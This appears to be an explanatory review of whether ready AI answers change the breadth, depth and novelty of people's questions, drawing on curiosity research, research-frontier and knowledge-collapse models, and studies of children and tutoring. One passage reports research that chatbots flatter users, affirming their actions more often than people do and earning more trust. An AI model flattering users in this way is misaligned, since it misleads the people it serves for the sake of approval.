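# Does Easy Access to AI Answers Change Which Questions People Ask?

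## What counts as a change in the questions people ask

A ready answer is one that takes the asker almost no time or effort to get. People have always had a few sources of ready answers, such as a parent in the next room, and later a calculator or a search engine. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Since then, people have been able to get ready answers on almost any subject. Researchers in several fields study how this affects the questions people ask next, and writers on the topic hold two opposite expectations.

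Kelly (2017), a technology writer at the magazine Wired, argues in *With AI, Answers Are Cheap, But Questions Are The Future* that every answer in science has raised at least two new questions, so people with free answers will have more to ask and good questions will become more valuable. In *When Answers Are Cheap*, a post on Kelly's blog, The Technium, Kelly describes hiring a human researcher to imitate a perfect search engine and finding that each instant answer led to three to five new questions. This is weak evidence about other people, since it comes from one unusually curious writer with a paid assistant. Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*, reported for Google, which has a commercial interest in the same view, that people who use AI Mode, its conversational form of search, "aren't just searching more, they're searching differently".

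The gloomier expectation is that getting an answer ends the inquiry. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a rough signal that they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests that the feeling of clarity is one such signal. On this view, once a matter feels clear, people are less likely to look into it further, whether or not they understand it. Nguyen was writing about conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics, and offered the idea as a plausible hypothesis. Information gap theory, which traces curiosity to a felt difference between what a person knows and wants to know, leads to a similar worry. The essay *When answers get cheap, good questions are the new scarcity* applies much the same idea to chatbots, arguing without data that people tend to stop asking when an answer feels good enough. Both the essay and Kelly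 predict that good questions will become the valuable thing, but they disagree about whether people will keep asking them.

Both expectations rest on cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid for mental work one would otherwise do oneself, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorizing it. Offloading frees effort, and Kelly's side expects people to spend it on the next question. But doing the work also prompts many questions. A walker with a paper map may notice that the road bends for no visible reason and wonder what used to stand there, while someone following spoken directions has less occasion to. People can also offload the asking by accepting the follow-up questions a chatbot suggests.

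### The things that can change

Someone whose boiler breaks might get a clear explanation from a chatbot, never think about boilers again, and spend the time saved asking about Portuguese verbs. That person has asked more questions, on more subjects, but has explored boilers in less depth. It therefore matters whether a claim is about the number, range or depth of people's questions.

Breadth is how many subjects a person's or a group's questions cover. Depth is how far the questions go into one subject. Someone who asks "When did the Black Death reach England?" and then asks why it spread so fast and how historians estimate the deaths has gone deeper without getting broader. Novelty is how much a question differs from earlier ones, often because it combines subjects that nobody had combined before. For example, a question about whether the plague changed how bell-founders trained their apprentices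 might be novel.

Difficulty is how much knowledge or work a question takes to answer, and it often differs from depth. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand is hard but not deep. Why the evening sky turns red is a deeper question, because it asks about causes, but the answer is in any encyclopedia. Difficulty also depends on the tools available. A question that took a programmer an afternoon in 2021 may now take a few seconds, so a researcher who wants to know whether people's questions have become harder has to decide whether to judge difficulty for a person working alone or for a person with a chatbot, and use the same standard throughout.

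Whether people ask at all can also change. If someone thinks of a question, guesses the answer and moves on, a log has no record of it. The logged questions can therefore look better from one year to the next just because people have stopped asking the worse ones.

Some of these changes might be slow. In *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, the neuroscientist Monosov (2026) treats asking as a choice that weighs quick relief from uncertainty against effort, later rewards and the value of leaving a question open. Monosov proposes that repeated fast, easy answers may change how people weigh these factors until long inquiries lose their appeal. This is a framework for future studies, and no data support it yet. If it is right, an experiment that lasts an hour will miss the effect.

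### One person and a whole community

Each person in a group can ask about more subjects while the group as a whole asks about fewer. For example, four neighbours without a chatbot might each ask about one subject: Ana about bees, Ben about tides, Chloe about tax and Dev about medieval bridges. A year after they get a chatbot, all four ask about sleep, diet and investing, perhaps because the chatbot suggests those subjects. Each neighbour now asks about three subjects instead of one, but the group asks about three instead of four. A survey that asked the neighbours whether they ask about more subjects than before would find the individual increase but miss the group's decline.

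Run the example backwards and it is specialisation. Each person narrows while the group widens, which is roughly how a university works.

Whether the individual or the group matters more depends on the purpose. A teacher cares about what one pupil asks. For science the group matters more, because a question that nobody takes up stays open however many questions each scientist asks. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined both in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a study of 41.3 million research papers. They measured the range of topics for science as a whole, but for individual scientists they counted papers, citations and career progress. These measures can't show whether each scientist's questions changed, because a scientist can publish more without asking about a wider range of topics.

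### Questions that only move

Displacement happens when questions move from one place to another, which changes the mix in each place but not what people ask in total. Suppose gardeners post 100 questions a week on a forum, 60 easy and 40 hard. When a chatbot becomes available, they take 50 of the easy questions to it instead. The forum then receives 10 easy questions and 40 hard ones, so the share of hard questions doubles from 40% to 80%.

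Suppose gardeners ask the same 100 questions as before, but now take the 50 easy ones to a chatbot and the 50 hard ones to a forum. Someone who studies only the forum will conclude that gardeners have become more sophisticated or, from the number of posts, half as curious. Someone who studies only the chatbot's logs will find 50 easy questions and conclude that the chatbot has made gardeners lazy.

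In practice, people may move their questions to a new place and change them at the same time. The best-known case where the two are hard to separate is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and where posting fell after ChatGPT appeared. Separating them would take records from both Stack Overflow and ChatGPT, covering the same people over the same period, and such records are scarce. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, analysed more than 200,000 ChatGPT conversations and noted that no public dataset allows a direct comparison of search-engine users and ChatGPT users over the same period. An experiment avoids part of this problem, because researchers can give the tool to half the participants and record everything both halves ask. But the sessions are usually short, and participants usually don't choose the task.

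### How researchers measure questions

Counting prompts is the easiest method, but a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that people are asking different questions. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that the average number of prompts per AI Mode session had more than doubled since January in data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Users may have been more curious, but they may also have had to rephrase after a poor answer, or a change in the product may have brought in different users. Longer prompts don't necessarily show a change either. According to Mohan, the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one, but "Tacoma bridge collapse cause" and "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse in 1940?" are the same question worded differently.

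Human judges, or an LLM standing in for them, rate how difficult questions are. Many in education use Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scale that runs from recalling a fact to evaluating an argument. It is easy to read too much into a high rating. Raz and Kenett (2024), in *Question-asking as a mechanism of information seeking*, found in their laboratory that the complexity of people's questions relates to creativity but not necessarily to curiosity.

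Researchers can measure novelty by looking for new combinations of topic labels. OpenAlex, the database of papers that Hao and colleagues used, attaches several labels to each paper. A researcher can list every pair of labels that has occurred up to some year and then count the later papers that contain a new pair. The same method works for questions once someone has labelled them. The result depends heavily on how specific the labels are, and can range from almost nothing being new with labels as broad as "medicine" and "history" to almost everything being new with very specific ones. Nonsense also tends to count as novel, because it often combines labels that have not appeared together before.

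Embedding spread measures breadth without any labels. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, which serve as its coordinates in a space where similar texts lie close together. The researcher finds the group's average point, measures how far each text lies from it, and takes the largest distance as the spread. For n texts at points p₁ to pₙ:

c = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

spread = the largest of the distances ‖pᵢ − c‖

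Hao and colleagues did this for papers in a space of 768 dimensions and called the result "knowledge extent". Yu and colleagues did it for what people type into ChatGPT, in a space of 384 dimensions.

One odd question can greatly increase the spread when it is measured as the distance from the average to the farthest question. For example, if four questions sit at 0, 2, 4 and 10 on a line, their average is 4 and the farthest is 6 away, so the spread is 6. Without the question at 10, the average falls to 2 and the spread to 2.

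Larger groups tend to score higher simply because they contain more odd questions. To correct for this, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 random papers from each group they compared and repeated the draw 1,000 times. They also calculated entropy, which measures how evenly papers spread over topics and so depends less on the single farthest paper. Yu and colleagues compared inputs that a search engine could have answered with inputs that it could not. The second group was almost four times as large, and they describe no correction for this. The largest distances were 1.0421 and 1.0826, but at the 95th percentile, which ignores the outermost 5% of each group, they report 1.0329 for both. Unless that is a misprint, the whole difference comes from a small share of unusual inputs.

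### Expected information gain

Distance from an average is no guide to whether a question is any good. One exact way to score a question is by how much its answer should tell the asker. Expected information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty from asking a question, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which applies the measure to language models, stresses that the calculation takes place before the answer is known. The unit is the bit. With N equally likely candidates the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, which is the number of times one would have to halve the candidates to get down to one. For a yes/no question:

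gain = uncertainty now − [P(yes) × uncertainty after a yes + P(no) × uncertainty after a no]

In a guessing game with eight equally likely faces, the player starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. If four of the faces wear glasses, asking about glasses leaves four faces, or 2 bits, whatever the answer, so the gain is 1 bit. If the player instead asks "Is it Maria?", there is a one in eight chance that the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise seven faces remain, which is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81, about 2.46 bits, so the gain is only about 0.54 bits.

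*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) explains that a yes/no question is most informative when it splits the possibilities evenly, which always yields exactly 1 bit. Over a whole game, repeatedly halving the set of faces always finds the right one in three questions, while naming faces one by one takes about 4.4 on average.

Psychologists use the measure to judge how well people ask questions. Much of that work rests on the hypothesis that people choose questions roughly as a good scientist plans experiments. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2019), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, argue that the wide use of this hypothesis calls for a critical look. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017) found that informativeness alone was not enough to model the questions people asked in a game. People also prefer short questions, because long compound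 ones burden a human answerer. They don't burden a chatbot, so people might ask it questions that would be rude to put to a person.

The measure needs a list of candidates with a probability for each. Nobody has such a list for "What should I be worrying about?", so the measure can be used to score questions within a problem but not the choice of problem. Efficiency also matters less when people can ask as many questions as they like. A player with unlimited guesses may as well try Maria, then Tom, then Ines. Easy access to answers would therefore probably lower the information gained per question, which need not mean that anyone is thinking worse.

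### From a list of links to a written answer

A list of links leaves the reading and comparing to the searcher. A chatbot writes one answer and keeps the conversation open, so the next question can be as short as "And in children?" Google now offers both links and written answers. Its AI Overviews are LLM-written summaries that appear among ordinary search results. In AI Mode, a model breaks one request into many searches and writes a single response with links (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). Someone who would once have typed a dozen searches to plan a trip may now type one and leave the rest to the model, so a drop in the number of searches people type may not mean that they are less curious.

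People also see these answers without choosing to. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn the summaries off, but after each search they can select a filter that shows only links. In July 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience.

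OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT at more than 1 billion weekly users. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* gives over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode. The companies count anyone who encounters a product even once in the period, and the same person can appear in every total, so these figures overstate how much people use the products. In the Similarweb data that Goodwin reported, AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026. Even so, researchers will have a hard time finding people who don't get ready answers to compare with those who do.

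## Models of how an answer changes the next question

Because such comparisons are hard to make, researchers have to rely more on theory. Theory is limited evidence, but it can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, so anyone who doubts the conclusion should be able to identify the assumption that fails. Researchers can also use it to decide what to look for. Psychologists have theories about why a person stops asking questions, and economists have models of which question a researcher takes up next and of what happens to shared knowledge when people put less effort into learning.

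### Curiosity as a gap

George Loewenstein proposed information gap theory in 1994. In Mishra and Henriksen's summary (*The Curiosity Paradox*, 2025), people become curious when they notice that they lack a specific piece of knowledge. General ignorance doesn't have the same effect. Noticing the gap is uncomfortable, and people look for the missing piece to end the discomfort. For example, people who have never heard of the Hanseatic League aren't curious about it, but learning that its merchants dominated Baltic trade for centuries might make them wonder why that dominance ended.

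An answer closes one gap in a person's knowledge, but it may also help them notice another, so this theory doesn't quite imply that ready answers will kill curiosity, though people often cite it as a reason to expect that. If a chatbot replies that trade moved to the Atlantic, one reader may be satisfied while another wants to know why the merchants didn't move too. The theory predicts that people keep asking only when the answer exposes another gap. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts, once as a finished explanation and once with a piece visibly missing, and counting the questions that follow, much as psychologists have done with children's follow-up questions. If the finished explanation prompted just as many questions, that would be evidence against the theory.

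Its key assumption is that not knowing feels bad. The psychologist Jordan Litman argued in 2008 that this is true of only one of two kinds of curiosity. Deprivation curiosity is the discomfort that Loewenstein described, and an answer relieves it. Discovery curiosity is the enjoyment of exploring, and people who feel it may be happy to stay uncertain for a while. A ready answer should end deprivation curiosity and encourage discovery curiosity. The same person can feel both. For example, a scientist may be desperate to fix one calculation and delighted by a strange result in the next.

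Mishra and Henriksen, who study education, use the distinction between deprivation and discovery curiosity to argue against flattering chatbots. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable, fluent answers highly. Someone with deprivation curiosity wants closure, and a chatbot provides it at once, even if the answer is partial or wrong. Mishra and Henriksen suggest that after enough repetitions, that person comes to associate learning with the relief of an answer and loses patience with uncertainty, which they call the deprivation curiosity trap. They expect people with discovery curiosity to do better, because such people may use a chatbot to compare perspectives and pursue "what if" questions. But they think the chatbot's smooth answers narrow those people's exploration too.

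The evidence they cite supports parts of this argument. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that users trusted the flattering models more and were more likely to return. Zedelius and colleagues (2022) found that people high in deprivation curiosity were more likely to accept false claims. Neither finding is about the questions people ask after an answer. The argument also combines two causes that can occur separately, flattery and the quick closing of knowledge gaps. A blunt chatbot that gives complete answers would close gaps just as fast as a flattering one, so if closing gaps is the problem, removing the flattery won't solve it. To test the trap, researchers would have to measure both kinds of curiosity, randomly assign people to flattering or neutral chatbots for several months, and see whether those high in deprivation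 curiosity gradually ask fewer follow-up questions.

In *How AI can distort human beliefs*, a short commentary in *Science*, Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane (2023) argue that a confident wrong answer from AI does lasting damage because the person stops looking for information. People form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable, and they are most open to new information while they are uncertain, as they are when they ask a chatbot a question. A confident answer resolves that uncertainty, so they become less curious and give less weight to later corrections.

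The argument draws on research about how people learn from other people, and it assumes that chatbots have the same effect. It also assumes that chatbots sound confident, which developers can change. The argument would fail if people checked as many other sources after a confident answer as after a hedged one, or if a correction worked equally well before and after the answer.

### Questions on a line

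These theories mostly concern whether people keep asking, rather than what they ask next. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models how researchers choose their next question. In the model, every question in a field is a point on a line, with similar questions close together, and its answer is a height above or below the line. The answers follow a Brownian path, a jagged random curve, so nearby questions tend to have similar answers, and the likely difference grows with distance.

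Once a few answers are known, anyone can guess at the others. Between two known answers, the best guess lies on the straight line that joins them. The model measures the uncertainty of a guess by its variance, the average squared error. For a question x between known points a and b:

variance = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

Beyond the last known point b, the variance is just the distance, x − b.

Suppose that researchers know the answers to questions 0 and 8. Question 4 has a variance of 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. Question 12 is also four steps from the nearest known answer, but its variance is 4 because it has a known answer on only one side. If someone answers question 4, the variances of questions 2 and 6 each fall from 1.5 to 1. The variance of question 12 stays at 4, because an answer between 0 and 8 doesn't reduce uncertainty about questions outside that range.

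In this model, an answer is valuable because it improves decisions on all the questions near it. Acting on a question is worth 1 − variance/q, where q is the highest variance society tolerates, and doing nothing is worth 0. If q is 2, answering question 4 raises the value of acting on question 2 from 0.25 to 0.5. The total of such improvements along the whole line is 2.67, and answering question 12 is worth the same. The most valuable answer beyond the frontier is always 3q past it, which here is question 14, and it is worth 3. An answer farther out is worth less because it leaves a stretch in the middle where guesses are poor.

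The researcher has to pay for the search. In the model, researchers search a range of possible answers and succeed if the true answer lies inside it, and the cost rises with the square of the range's width. For an even chance of success, the range has to be about 1.9 units wide for question 4 and 2.7 for question 12, so question 12 costs twice as much. Researchers choose the question and the effort that give the best expected value after costs. If cost and value have equal weight, the example works out like this:

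| Question | Variance | Value of the answer | Chance of success at the best effort | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.67 | 57% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.67 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 14 | 6 | 3.00 | 29% | 0.46 |

Even ambitious researchers who care only about being useful may stay near known answers, because question 4 is worth as much to society as question 12 and they are much more likely to answer it.

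Once the answers at 0, 4 and 8 are known, the best remaining question between them has a net value of only 0.13, so the next researcher goes past 8, to about 12, and the one after that to about 16. Research moves outward in short steps, and each step leaves a gap too small to be worth filling. Carnehl and Schneider show that a patient funder may do better by funding a "moonshot", a question more than 3q past the frontier. It is a poor investment on its own, but it opens a wide gap that later researchers can fill easily. In one of their cases, the best moonshot is five to six times q past the frontier, and the next researcher works on the question halfway between the old frontier and the moonshot.

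A ready answer roughly means that searching takes no effort. In that case, the researcher in the example would skip question 4 and go straight to question 14, because 3 is more than 2.67. Easy answers would make questions more novel, as Kelly expects, but only up to a point, because nobody in the model would choose to go farther than 3q. The funder would also lose the reason to pay for moonshots, because the effort of searching had kept the steps short. Evidence that researchers stay closer to known answers when a tool makes all questions equally easy to answer would count against the model.

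A line greatly simplifies a real field. Carnehl and Schneider's model is meant for questions within one mature discipline, such as working out the shapes of proteins. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies the same kind of path to AI systems, and it also acknowledges that real tasks have many dimensions and that the path is a convenient benchmark. With many dimensions, a question may be close to known answers in one respect and far from them in another.

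A bigger problem for this topic is that Carnehl and Schneider's model assumes all questions exist from the start. An answer can only reduce uncertainty, and the reduction depends on where the question lies, not on what the answer is, so an astonishing result and a dull one lead to the same next question. The model therefore rules out, without testing it, Kelly's claim that answers create new questions. In an appendix, Carnehl and Schneider discuss discoveries that open a new field. Their model leaves out careers, the race to publish first and journals' bias towards positive results, any of which could also keep researchers close to existing knowledge.

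### Tools that work best near known answers

AI tools make some questions easier to answer than others. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) extends the model to AI that is good at interpolating, which means filling in answers between known points. In one version, the AI reduces the effort scientists need within established fields, which draws research toward those fields. In the example without AI, after someone answers question 4, the next researcher heads for question 12. Suppose that researcher has a tool that cuts the effort of searching between known points by 95% but doesn't help beyond them. Question 2 is now worth 0.54 after subtracting effort, narrowly ahead of the 0.52 available past the frontier, so the researcher fills that small gap instead.

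In the other version, the AI fills gaps for the people who use the knowledge, such as doctors or officials. Gans finds that this leads scientists to ask clearly more novel questions only if the AI is sufficiently advanced. They ignore a weak AI, and with a moderate one they "work to the AI", choosing questions that suit the range it can handle. In *Growth in AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) adds a trade-off between how wide a gap an AI can span and how accurately it fills that gap, and finds that AI can make research more efficient in the short term while slowing the advance of new ideas.

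This prediction is subtler than Kelly's or the gloomy one, but it is harder to refute, because one can call the AI moderate if questions become less novel and advanced if they become more novel. It can be tested only if researchers measure the AI's range separately, before looking at what scientists do. A steady rise in novelty from the weakest tools to the strongest would then count against it.

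The assumption that AI mainly interpolates is also weaker in fields where a computer can check the result, as with formal proofs. There, AI can find new things without a human having explored the area. A tool can also make some questions pointless while making others easier. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) separates these two effects in a model and tests it on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Experiments that only recover what the AI already predicts lose value, while experiments that start from the prediction, say to see how a drug binds to the protein, become cheaper.

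### The streetlight effect

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, by Hoelzemann and co-authors, argues that in research, accurate data about some options can make people explore less and leave the whole group worse off. The title refers to an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

A made-up example shows how new data can keep researchers from finding the best project without anybody making a mistake. Of five projects, one is worth 10, one is worth 6 and three are worth nothing, but nobody knows which is which. Five researchers each choose a project independently. If they choose at random, each expects to get 3.2, and there is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds the best project, which everyone can then build on. Now suppose a dataset shows which project is worth 6. A random choice among the other four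 would be worth 2.5 on average, so all five researchers choose the known project. Each gets almost twice the earlier expected value, but nobody finds the project worth 10.

If the dataset had revealed one of the worthless projects instead, the researchers would have avoided it, and the chance of finding the best one would have risen to 76%. The harm comes from data about options that are good enough to settle for. Chatbots could cause the same harm, since they readily offer decent, well-documented answers. If all five researchers ask the same chatbot for a promising topic, they may well get the same one.

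The argument assumes that researchers get one try, or at least that they care mostly about their own next result. Researchers who had many tries, or who earned a large reward for finding the best project, would look beyond the projects the tool covers well. The argument also assumes that the tool gives better information about some projects than others, since equally good information about every project would have no such effect. The prediction fails if groups with partial data about a good but not the best option explore as widely as groups with no data.

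### Knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), the supply of known answers can shrink, whereas in the models above it only grows. For example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug mainly to get a system working, but may also write up the fix, which helps other engineers for years. If an AI supplies the fix, the engineer loses the main reason to do that work, and nobody writes up the fix.

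In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge of the case, such as one patient's symptoms. The specific knowledge has no value without the general. Effort spent on learning produces both kinds, but people gain personally only from what they learn about their own case. The AI gives advice about the case and adds nothing to general knowledge. The better its advice, the less effort people put into learning, and the less they add to general knowledge. The model doesn't include questions, so applying it here means assuming that learning effort consists largely of asking them, which seems reasonable for programmers on a forum.

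The stock also loses value as the world changes, which the model calls drift:

next stock = 1 / (drift + 1 / (stock + contributions))

With a drift of 0.1, a stock of 5 and contributions of 5 per period, the stock stays at 5. If AI advice halves contributions to 2.5 and they stay there, the stock falls to about 4.3 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.9, far from a collapse. But learning about your own case is less useful when there is less general knowledge to apply it to, so people cut their effort again and contributions fall below 2.5.

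Whether this spiral ends depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. The critical value is 4. When the stock is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it varies with the square of the stock, while the effort people choose varies with the stock raised to the power of half the elasticity. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people's effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, their effort falls to a half, which is more than enough, and the stock recovers.

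Above 4, a sufficiently accurate AI reduces the stock to zero wherever it starts, and a somewhat less accurate one does so if the stock starts low. Below 4, more accurate AI still shrinks the stock, but the stock doesn't get stuck at zero. In both cases, long-run welfare falls once the AI's advice passes a certain accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having regulators make the advice less accurate, and find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

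An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that if the reward for effort fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that the whole result depends on this elasticity, that nobody has measured it, and that it probably differs between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and liability to keep them learning, while someone asking how to unblock a sink does not.

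Kallel and El Louadi have a stronger objection to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold's predicted structures are general knowledge that every biologist can use. An assistant can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, which adds more to general knowledge with less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this in an extension where AI makes discoveries of its own, and the stock of general knowledge settles at a low level instead of zero. But they hold the rate of discovery fixed while the AI's advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let the two rise together, and then the stock can grow. The same AI model often both makes discoveries and gives advice, so their version seems more realistic, at least in fields where people can check the discoveries. In another extension, better AI also pools human knowledge better, and the original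 conclusion holds only if the pooling improves slowly enough.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes identical generations that never overlap. Real communities include older people who hand on what they know whether or not they benefit. In the model, a group that kept contributing knowledge regardless of AI would act as a steady inflow, which prevents total collapse but not decline.

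People may also put the effort they save into other questions, as Kelly expects. Kallel and El Louadi say this would refute the model if people share what they learn from those questions. They say the model would also be refuted if public contributions stayed stable in fields where people use AI heavily, after researchers allow for contributions that only moved elsewhere. The model's most distinctive testable prediction is that AI advice will eventually get worse in the fields that depend on it most, because the shared knowledge behind it will have shrunk. Hardly any other theory of ready answers implies this.

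Even without a collapse, people's knowledge may become lopsided. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a companion model in which replacing several specialised systems for pooling knowledge with one global system worsens learning on at least one subject. This resembles the neighbours who all take up sleep, diet and investing and drop bees and bridges.

### What each model predicts

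| Model | Key assumption | Prediction for the next question | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gap (Loewenstein) | Noticing a specific gap is unpleasant | People stop when the answer leaves no visible gap and continue when it exposes one | Complete and incomplete answers prompt equally many follow-up questions |
| Deprivation curiosity trap (Mishra and Henriksen) | Flattering answers reward the wish for closure | People who seek closure ask less and less over time | Months with a flattering chatbot change nothing compared with a neutral one |
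| Confident answers (Kidd and Birhane) | People treat a chatbot like a knowledgeable person | People stop checking after a confident answer, and late corrections fail | People check as much after confident answers as after hedged ones |
| Questions on a line (Carnehl and Schneider) | Similar questions have similar answers, and all questions exist from the start | Costly search keeps questions near known answers; if all search is cheap, they move outward, up to a limit | Equally cheap search for every question draws researchers inward |
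| AI that fills gaps (Gans) | AI is best between known answers | AI that cuts scientists' costs draws them inward; AI that helps users makes questions less novel at moderate ability and more novel at high ability | Novelty rises steadily with the AI's separately measured range |
| Streetlight effect (Hoelzemann and co-authors) | People have few tries and data about only some options | People crowd onto the good option they can see | Groups with partial data explore as widely as groups with none |
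| Knowledge collapse (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Effort responds strongly to its reward, and AI adds little general knowledge | People do less of the asking that feeds shared knowledge | Public contributions hold up after allowing for displacement, and AI advice doesn't get worse |

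## What people ask after a parent, teacher or tutor answers

Psychologists have recorded what children do after a parent gives them an answer. Most of the learners in these studies were under six, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how an adult will use a chatbot. But the studies do cover behaviour just after an answer arrives, which is what the models predict.

### Young children at home

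In *Children's questions*, Chouinard (2007) analyzed transcripts of four children aged one to five. The transcripts contained about 25,000 questions from more than 200 hours of talk, according to *What Children Learn from Questioning* (2015), an article from ASCD, an American association for educators. At home with a familiar adult, the children asked one to three questions a minute. About two-thirds of the questions sought information, and most of the rest were requests for help, permission or clarification. By age three, about a quarter of their questions asked how or why.

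When these children got an uninformative reply, they kept asking, which suggests they weren't asking so many questions just to hold an adult's attention. Chouinard also reports a study in which 112 parent-child pairs each walked through a zoo with live animals, drawings of animals or models. The children were less likely to ask deep questions about the drawings and models than about the live animals.

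In 2009, Frazier, Gelman and Wellman studied the replies to more than 3,100 how and why questions from six children aged two to four, Live Science reported. The children got an explanation only about 37% of the time. After an explanation, they were more than four times as likely to ask a follow-up question as after a reply without one, and less than half as likely to repeat the original question.

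Six children is a small sample, so the team also ran an experiment with 42 preschoolers. Adults showed them odd things, such as a story about a child who poured orange juice on his cereal, and waited for them to ask why. The adult then gave either a reason (the child thought the pitcher held milk) or an irrelevant remark (the adult likes milk on cereal). Children repeated their question more than 20% of the time after the remark and 1% of the time after the reason.

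The repeated questions show that children can tell when a reply hasn't answered their question. The follow-up questions matter more here, because Kelly predicts that answers lead to new questions, while information gap theory predicts this only when the answer exposes another gap in what the person knows.

Later work supports the finding about repeated questions better than the one about follow-ups. Frazier, Gelman and Wellman (2016), in *Young Children Prefer and Remember Satisfying Explanations*, tested 69 four- and five-year-olds and again found that they were satisfied with explanations and dissatisfied with non-explanations. Kurkul and Corriveau, in *Question, Explanation, Follow-Up*, analysed older recordings of 37 four-year-olds, about half from poorer families and half from middle-class ones. When these children asked how or why, they repeated the question or disagreed after 34% of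 unsatisfactory replies but 2.6% of good explanations.

However, the children usually said nothing more after a good explanation. According to the combined counts in the tables, they did not react to 27 of the 38 explanations, compared with 28 of the 97 poor replies. They agreed, added a detail or asked a follow-up question after 16% of the explanations and 21% of the poor replies, so there was no sign of a fourfold difference.

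When children had asked only for a fact, they agreed, added something or asked more in 21 of 33 cases (64%) if the adult added an explanation, compared with 107 of 432 cases (25%) if the adult gave only the fact. But the sample of 33 is small, and 19 of the 21 responses came from middle-class children. Kurkul and Corriveau put agreement and follow-up questions in one category, so their tables don't show how many of these responses were questions, and it remains uncertain how often a good answer leads to a new question.

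The middle-class children asked 684 questions in total and the poorer children 388. Middle-class adults explained more often, in about 40% of their replies to how and why questions, compared with 21% for the poorer families. Kurkul and Corriveau suggest that children who get unsatisfactory replies may gradually give up asking. If so, a source that always explains should keep people asking. But children who got more satisfactory replies didn't ask a significantly larger share of information-seeking questions (the correlation was 0.23). With only 37 children, the study can't rule out a modest effect.

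### From a classroom to a tutor

Children ask much less at school than at home. ASCD describes a study in which Tizard and Hughes recorded English four-year-olds at home and at nursery school. The children often asked a series of connected questions on one subject at home, but almost never at nursery school. Young children still treat adults at school as people to learn from. Wong, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Young Children's Directed Question Asking in Preschool Classrooms*, recorded 30 children during free play and found that questions made up a larger share of what they said to adults than of what they said to one another. The difference was greatest for questions aimed at learning.

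*Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) compared how often older students ask questions in classrooms and in one-to-one tutoring. Earlier studies had found a median of three student questions per class per hour. In an average class of 26.7 students, that is 0.11 questions per student per hour, or about one every nine hours. Graesser and Person recorded tutoring sessions with 27 university students taking a research methods course and 13 seventh graders struggling with algebra. With a tutor, a student asked an average of 26.5 questions an hour, about 240 times the classroom rate.

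This doesn't mean that the students were 240 times as curious. If everyone in an average class asked questions at the tutoring rate, the teacher would get one every five seconds, so a lesson doesn't have time for most of the questions students could ask. Embarrassment is another barrier, which tutoring reduces because no classmates are listening. But students often don't notice what they don't know, and having someone available to answer doesn't solve that by itself.

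Graesser and Person also report that students learning about woodwind instruments with a program called Point and Query asked about 135 questions an hour. But asking was the only way to learn anything from the program, and students picked their questions from a menu, much as chatbot users can pick from suggested follow-up questions. These conditions may explain the high rate, so the three figures together don't necessarily show that people ask more questions as answers get easier to obtain.

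In the first half of the research methods course, students who asked more questions tended to score lower on exams (a correlation of −0.56), probably because weaker students had more to ask about. In the second half the correlation was close to zero. The share of a student's questions that were why, how or what-if questions correlated positively with scores, at 0.36 in the first half and 0.47 in the second, though only the second figure was significant by the usual two-tailed test. These questions were a minority, and more than nine in ten student questions were at the lowest level of Bloom's taxonomy, which covers knowledge of facts, conventions and principles.

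Graesser and Person didn't test whether better questions cause better scores. Students who understand more can probably ask better questions, and the tutoring topics differed between the two halves of the course. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994) found in *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* that the quality of students' questions was only a marginal indicator of their understanding, and that their answers were a better indicator. So a chatbot log full of simple questions is weak evidence that its users understand little.

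### A lesson that seems complete

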